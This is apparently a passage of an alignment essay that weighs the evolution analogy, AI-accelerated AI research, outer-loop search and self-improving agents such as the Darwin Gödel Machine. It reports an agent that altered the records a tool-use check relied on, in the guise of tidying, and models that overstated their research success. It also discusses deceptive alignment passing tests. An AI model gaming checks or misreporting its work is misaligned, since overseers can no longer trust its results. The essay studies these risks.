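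A reader of Pope's essay asked whether language models that reason at great length already come close to meeting the conditions. Another reader replied that training can act on the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution has no access to what an animal experiences. The same reader added that such a model already has some representation of human values when it starts reasoning. The first difference helps only if developers train on the reasoning. Some alignment researchers advise against that because it could make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

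### AI that speeds up AI research

Pope thought fast progress could still come from AI systems doing AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of people. He expected this to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study as it happened. He also expected most alignment techniques to keep working on the improved systems, except those that depend on a model's internal structure.

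*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Mowshowitz (2026) reports the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

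The public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

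On the crude assumption that the contributions add up, METR's central figures imply that AI contributes about 0.8 times the old rate of progress and everything else about 1.2 times. Pope's kink would then still be ahead, but close. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

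In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that benchmarks favor problems whose answers a program can check. He points to an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering, but made poor use of feedback and didn't start over when an approach had clearly failed. This is a good reason not to extend METR's estimate to all of research, though agents may not need to be good at every part of research to speed up the work of a lab's human researchers.

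So far the record fits Pope's expectation better than a sudden jump. A doubling is far smaller than a factor of 100,000, and outsiders could measure it as it happened. But the record doesn't refute Soares, who said that the sharp left turn need not involve AI improving itself.

### What the analogy shows about objectives

Pope had a separate objection to using evolution as evidence about objectives. He argued that each person starts learning afresh, so a modern human is a new training run on different data, rather than the same trained system as their ancestors moved to a new environment. Contraception is therefore not an example of a system that behaved well in training and then differently in use.

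This objection works when human evolution is compared with an ordinary AI model, but much less well when it is compared with an AI-GA. The outer loop of an AI-GA selects a learner that, when used, learns in the real world from experiences the search never scored. Much the same happened with the human brain. Pope also thought that a model's values come mostly from its training data and that architecture is roughly neutral. If so, searching for architectures is much less of a problem for alignment than searching for environments, which supply the data.

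Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison with evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but led their descendants to eat Oreos and Doritos once they could manufacture food. He argued that better technology had turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

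*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener, supports the opposite conclusion, because too much sugar harms health and fertility and a substitute brings people closer to what evolution selected for. That may be true of the outcome, but people use sweeteners for their own reasons, rarely to have more descendants. The example shows that a mind with other goals can sometimes do what its selection process favored, but it gives little reason to rely on that happening.

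*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a broader reply, argues that people are not so badly misaligned with evolution. Natural selection favors the spread of traits, not of DNA molecules, and most people do want a future with many people like themselves. A commenter answered that humans reproduce much better than chance but much worse than they could, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. The essay's better argument is that evolution selects genomes rather than training individual brains, and there may be no genome of reasonable size that makes every adult care about one abstract goal, whatever their upbringing. Evolution's failure to find one would then be weak evidence about training a network's weights directly.

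The essay accepts only a weak conclusion, that a selection process can produce a mind with goals other than the ones it selected for. For ordinary training, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are more direct evidence that a goal can fail to carry over, and the essay is right that such evidence should now count for more than analogies. But the essay also concedes that people would probably fail to make an AI do what they want by specifying only its architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each learning step), though it adds that nobody is trying to do this. An AI-GA comes close to this approach, unless people also train the resulting learner directly on what they want.

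Byrnes returned to the dispute in January 2025. He agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, and he replaced evolution in the analogy with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designed the human brain by hand 100,000 years ago. Ev wrote a learning algorithm, added sensible drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, tested the design in the Africa of the time, and left. Today she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. The story involves no outer-loop search. Ev is surprised because people kept learning, and what they learned kept changing the world and their options in it.

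Byrnes thought Pope had explained how people pass ideas on but neglected how they pick out the good ones and build on them. An AI that could do all of this by itself, in any field, would keep meeting ideas and options absent from its training. Byrnes called the arrival of that ability the "sharp left turn" and thought it might take a couple of years. He judged that the public models of January 2025 did not have the ability to any significant degree, so their good behavior had not yet tested the pessimists' claim. AI's role in research has grown a lot since then, so that judgment may no longer hold.

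Optimists such as Pope reply that people usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one, and can teach an AI to oppose it too. Developers can also watch and correct their systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Paul Christiano has similarly argued that breeding for friendliness might keep working far beyond current human abilities if the smartest friendly humans did the selecting continuously and carefully. Byrnes agreed that close supervision would make a big difference, but doubted that people could keep up with an AI that learns by itself. Designing the learning algorithm by hand would not be enough, since Ev did that and still could not predict what people would come to want.

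## Whether hand-designed systems are easier to understand and align

In 2019 Clune expected that people would better understand a machine, and have more control over its values, if they had built it piece by piece. Control and understanding don't always go together. Breeders made foxes tame without knowing how a fox's brain works, and a programmer can read every line of a program and still be wrong about what it will do.

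### Writing the search by hand

Hubinger and colleagues suggested a way to use hand design against inner optimizers. If search helps with a task, people can write the search procedure themselves and use training only to learn the objective, a function that scores the outcomes the search considers. The strongest chess and Go programs in 2019 worked roughly like this, with learned rules of thumb guiding the hand-written search.

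A system gains less from learning to search if people have already written a search into it. In the toy model of the base optimizer's budget, 10,000 bits spread over 1,000 kinds of task supply 10 bits for each. If doing a task well takes 100 bits, tuning alone falls far short, and a model that has learned to search will score much better. But if a hand-written search supplies 90 of those bits, tuning can supply the other 10.

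Writing the search by hand depends on knowing a good search procedure for the task. The rules of chess define the legal moves, but nobody has a comparable list of ways to run a research project. If the hand-written search suits the task poorly, a learned search still gives the system an advantage. A large network that scores outcomes might also run its own search to compute the score.

The learned objective is a harder problem than the search, even when a programmer writes the search by hand. Training still selects the objective only by the behavior it leads to, so an agent trained in mazes with red doors could still learn to seek red things. The dangerous case combines a wrong objective with effective search, and a programmer who adds the search has already supplied one of those two parts.

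When a hand-designed system has a separate scoring function, people can test that function directly instead of first searching the weights for the objective. For example, they can give it a maze with a blue door and a red box and see which it scores higher. Because the critic in CoinRun was a separate part with a known job, Langosco and colleagues could discover that it valued the wall and not the coin. Such tests cover only the situations people think to try.

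Byrnes has proposed writing an AI's innate drives by hand too. Programmers would decide what rewards and punishes the learner, as the human genome does with hunger and pain, and the learner would build its own model of the world. Byrnes admits that the most important drives are the hardest to write. Hunger can depend on a simple measurement, but concern for other people has to respond to concepts that the learner will not have formed when the programmers write the code. Human brains manage this, but nobody understands in enough detail how they do it.

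### Adding an outer loop to a short-sighted learner

Designers can also try to make a system safer by limiting what it takes into account. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such a limit still holds when someone adds an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues' motivating example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. A learner that optimizes only its current prediction gains nothing from the second method, because the benefit comes later. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not exist.

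One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward is

$R_t = C_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}C_t - \tfrac{1}{2}$

where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent cooperates in round $t$ and 0 if it defects. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers set the learning rule to count only the current round, so the agent should learn to defect. In this test defecting is the desired result, since it means that the limit works.

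The outer loop was population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the size of the learning step. Agents trained without the outer loop almost always defected, while those trained with it in large populations often cooperated, even though the reward was the same. The outer loop kept the agents that were scoring well, often because their earlier cooperation was now raising their scores.

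The same thing happened with a simple prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation in the other at the next step. Such a guess raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25, so a learner that minimized only its immediate error would avoid it. Learners in large populations often guessed above 0.5 anyway.

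A hand-written learning rule can fail even without an outer loop. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only the current round, but in three of five runs the agent still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperating just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and defecting just after it had defected, when the reward was −½. The two actions could therefore look about equally good. Someone reading the Q-learning rule could easily have missed this, even though the rule fits on one line.

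Krueger and colleagues then simulated the news recommender, with users who grew more interested in whatever topic the system showed them and who left if they disliked it. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, there was less change with population-based training than with ordinary training, so a test on weak learners would have been falsely reassuring.

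The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its investments. In the two simple tests, this reduced undesired behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender.

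These learners were too small to run an inner search, and the policy in the cooperation game had only one adjustable number, so the experiment is not evidence that outer loops create inner optimizers. It is more relevant to one possible defense against deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends past the next change to the weights, and developers might try to prevent such objectives by training systems to care only about the present. An outer loop that selects over longer periods could counteract that training. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be in a large modern system.

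### Searching over weights and searching over code

Two searches published in 2025 produced results that differ greatly in how much of them people can read. In one, at Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) searched for a reinforcement learning rule. People normally write such a rule as an equation, but here it was a neural network, called the meta-network, which gave random instructions at first. A large population of agents used it to learn, each in its own environment. An outer loop repeatedly estimated how to change the meta-network so that the agents would do better, then made the change.

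The agents also made extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the search could find useful things to predict. A rule discovered on a standard set of Atari games worked well on two collections of games not used in its discovery. A rule discovered on all three sets also trained agents on other new games, including Sokoban. The discovered rules outperformed many human-designed ones and improved as the researchers added environments.

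This is evidence for Clune's prediction that search would replace hand-designed learning rules, and against Byrnes's expectation in 2021 that people would keep inventing them. Byrnes had argued that an outer loop gets too little information if it must wait for a single score from each long-lived learner. Oh and colleagues partly avoided that problem by calculating a gradient for the whole meta-network. But they did this in games, and searching over learners that each need months of real-world experience would still be slow.

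The researchers found that some of the extra predictions tracked large rewards that were about to arrive, and others tracked how random the agent's choices would soon be. This identifies what some of the predictions correspond to but doesn't explain how the rule uses them. DeepMind has published the rule's weights, so anyone can train an agent with it, but nobody can check it line by line as they could an equation. Such rules can sometimes be translated into formulas, however. Other researchers have analyzed a learned part of a reinforcement learning algorithm and used what they found to write a new rule as a formula.

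The other search, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied the code around a language model and left the model's weights unchanged. Clune was one of the senior researchers. The search started with a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent examined records of its past attempts, proposed an improvement, and rewrote its own code to implement it. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

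After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the changes, progress soon slowed. The improvements also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on SWE-bench rose from 19% to 59.5%.

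People can read the changes that improved the agent. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. A later one could replace a specific piece of text, provided that text appeared only once. Other changes had the agent try a task several times and ask a language model to choose the best attempt. A human engineer could have written any of these changes, and another could review them.

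The record of changes also helped the researchers understand a failure. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from falsely writing that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score on the automatic check after only two changes, without fixing the problem. The stored code change showed exactly how it had altered the records that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave the relevant part alone. Another agent, with a slightly lower score, had reduced the problem.

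A reviewer who read the change without knowing how the check worked could have taken it for tidying, because the comments in the new code described it as a switch to a structured format. The code also doesn't establish why the agent made the change. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which makes an accident more plausible. But they also found that agents cheated the check more often when they could see that code, which is hard to explain if all such cases are accidents.

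| System | What people wrote | What the search set | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | Architecture and learning rule | Weights | The architecture and rule, but little of the trained network |
| Discovered learning rule | The search and the design of the networks | The learning rule, as weights | What some of its predictions track |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The first agent and the selection procedure | The agent's code | Every change to the code, but not the language model's reasons |

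The comparison supports the view that how easy a system is to understand depends mainly on what the search varies. The parts of an ordinary network that training sets are hard to understand, even when people chose everything else. For example, people designed every layer of the Sokoban network, but researchers have only partly worked out what it learned. A search for a learning rule does not have to produce a network. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared searches over black-box functions with a method in which language models propose the algorithm as code.

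Code from a search is not automatically readable, though. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes are easy to follow largely because a language model trained on human programs wrote them, with descriptive names, comments and tests. Nothing in a search that altered programs at random would keep them tidy. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex to interpret.

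Readable code also helps only if someone reads it. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written 80% of the code merged at the company, as Salvaggio notes. At that scale, people will probably rely on AI systems to review much of the code, and the weights of those systems are opaque too.

Replacing an equation with a meta-network has a drawback for alignment, even though the trained agents would be opaque in both cases. With an equation, designers at least know what training rewards and can look for mistakes like the one in the Q-learning test, whereas what they know about a discovered rule is that it produced high scores in the environments they tried. People still choose the rewards the rule receives, so it does not meet Pope's condition that the learner's own training objective leave out human values.

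### Self-improving AI in 2026

Clune has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026), he gives three reasons. He thinks the benefits, such as cures for diseases, outweigh the risks. He also thinks people will inevitably build the technology, so it is better for those who care about safety to be among them. And he thinks the same methods can make AI safer, because open-ended search can automatically find a model's surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then fix.

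The argument from inevitability leaves out timing. Even if self-improving AI is certain to arrive, another capable company may bring it sooner, when people understand these systems less well. Whether Clune's involvement helps therefore depends on whether it improves safety enough to make up for any lost time. The third reason is more specific. Automated search probably will find failures that people would miss, but it works best on failures that are visible in behavior, and a deceptively aligned model would behave well during the tests. Clune promises that Recursive will prioritize safety and expand that work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he does not name any result that would make the company stop.

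Recursive's website describes the company's goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that anyone can promise the safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that researchers were only beginning to learn how to analyze even the simplest decision-making systems, and Conitzer is not sure that they have become much better at it. The Sokoban studies are an advance, but they examined a small network that plays one game.

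Conitzer also questions plans to hand alignment research over to AI. If people automate it fully, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right without later corrections. This objection applies less to the tools Clune describes, as long as the process stays slow and simple enough for people to decide what counts as a failure and check the repairs.

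Most self-improving agents described so far change the code around an existing model. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that maintained its archive and chose which agents to develop. More recent systems such as Hyperagents let the AI edit its own improvement procedure, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while it works on a task. These designs leave people less time to review a change before it takes effect, and make it more important to keep the record of changes where the agent cannot edit it.

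Inventing better ways to train models is a different skill, and the models of 2026 have had limited success at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. In the published method, which people devised, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also tended to overstate their success, so people who supervise such work cannot rely on the AI's own summary.

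This test covered a single invention, and it doesn't conflict with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if people supply most of the new ideas. It can also carry out the basic steps of training. Conitzer asked a publicly available AI to train a language model from scratch. From that single instruction it produced a small, not very good model, and it tried various improvements when asked.

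None of these systems does what Clune originally proposed, which was to have a search produce the architecture, the learning rule and the environments together. A search discovered the reinforcement learning rule that new agents use, but people supplied the games. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a language model that already has most of the ability, and whatever objectives that model has came from its earlier training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model. People could still read that code, but it would shape the new model as a genome shapes a brain, and the model's objectives would be in weights that neither a person nor the search had written directly.
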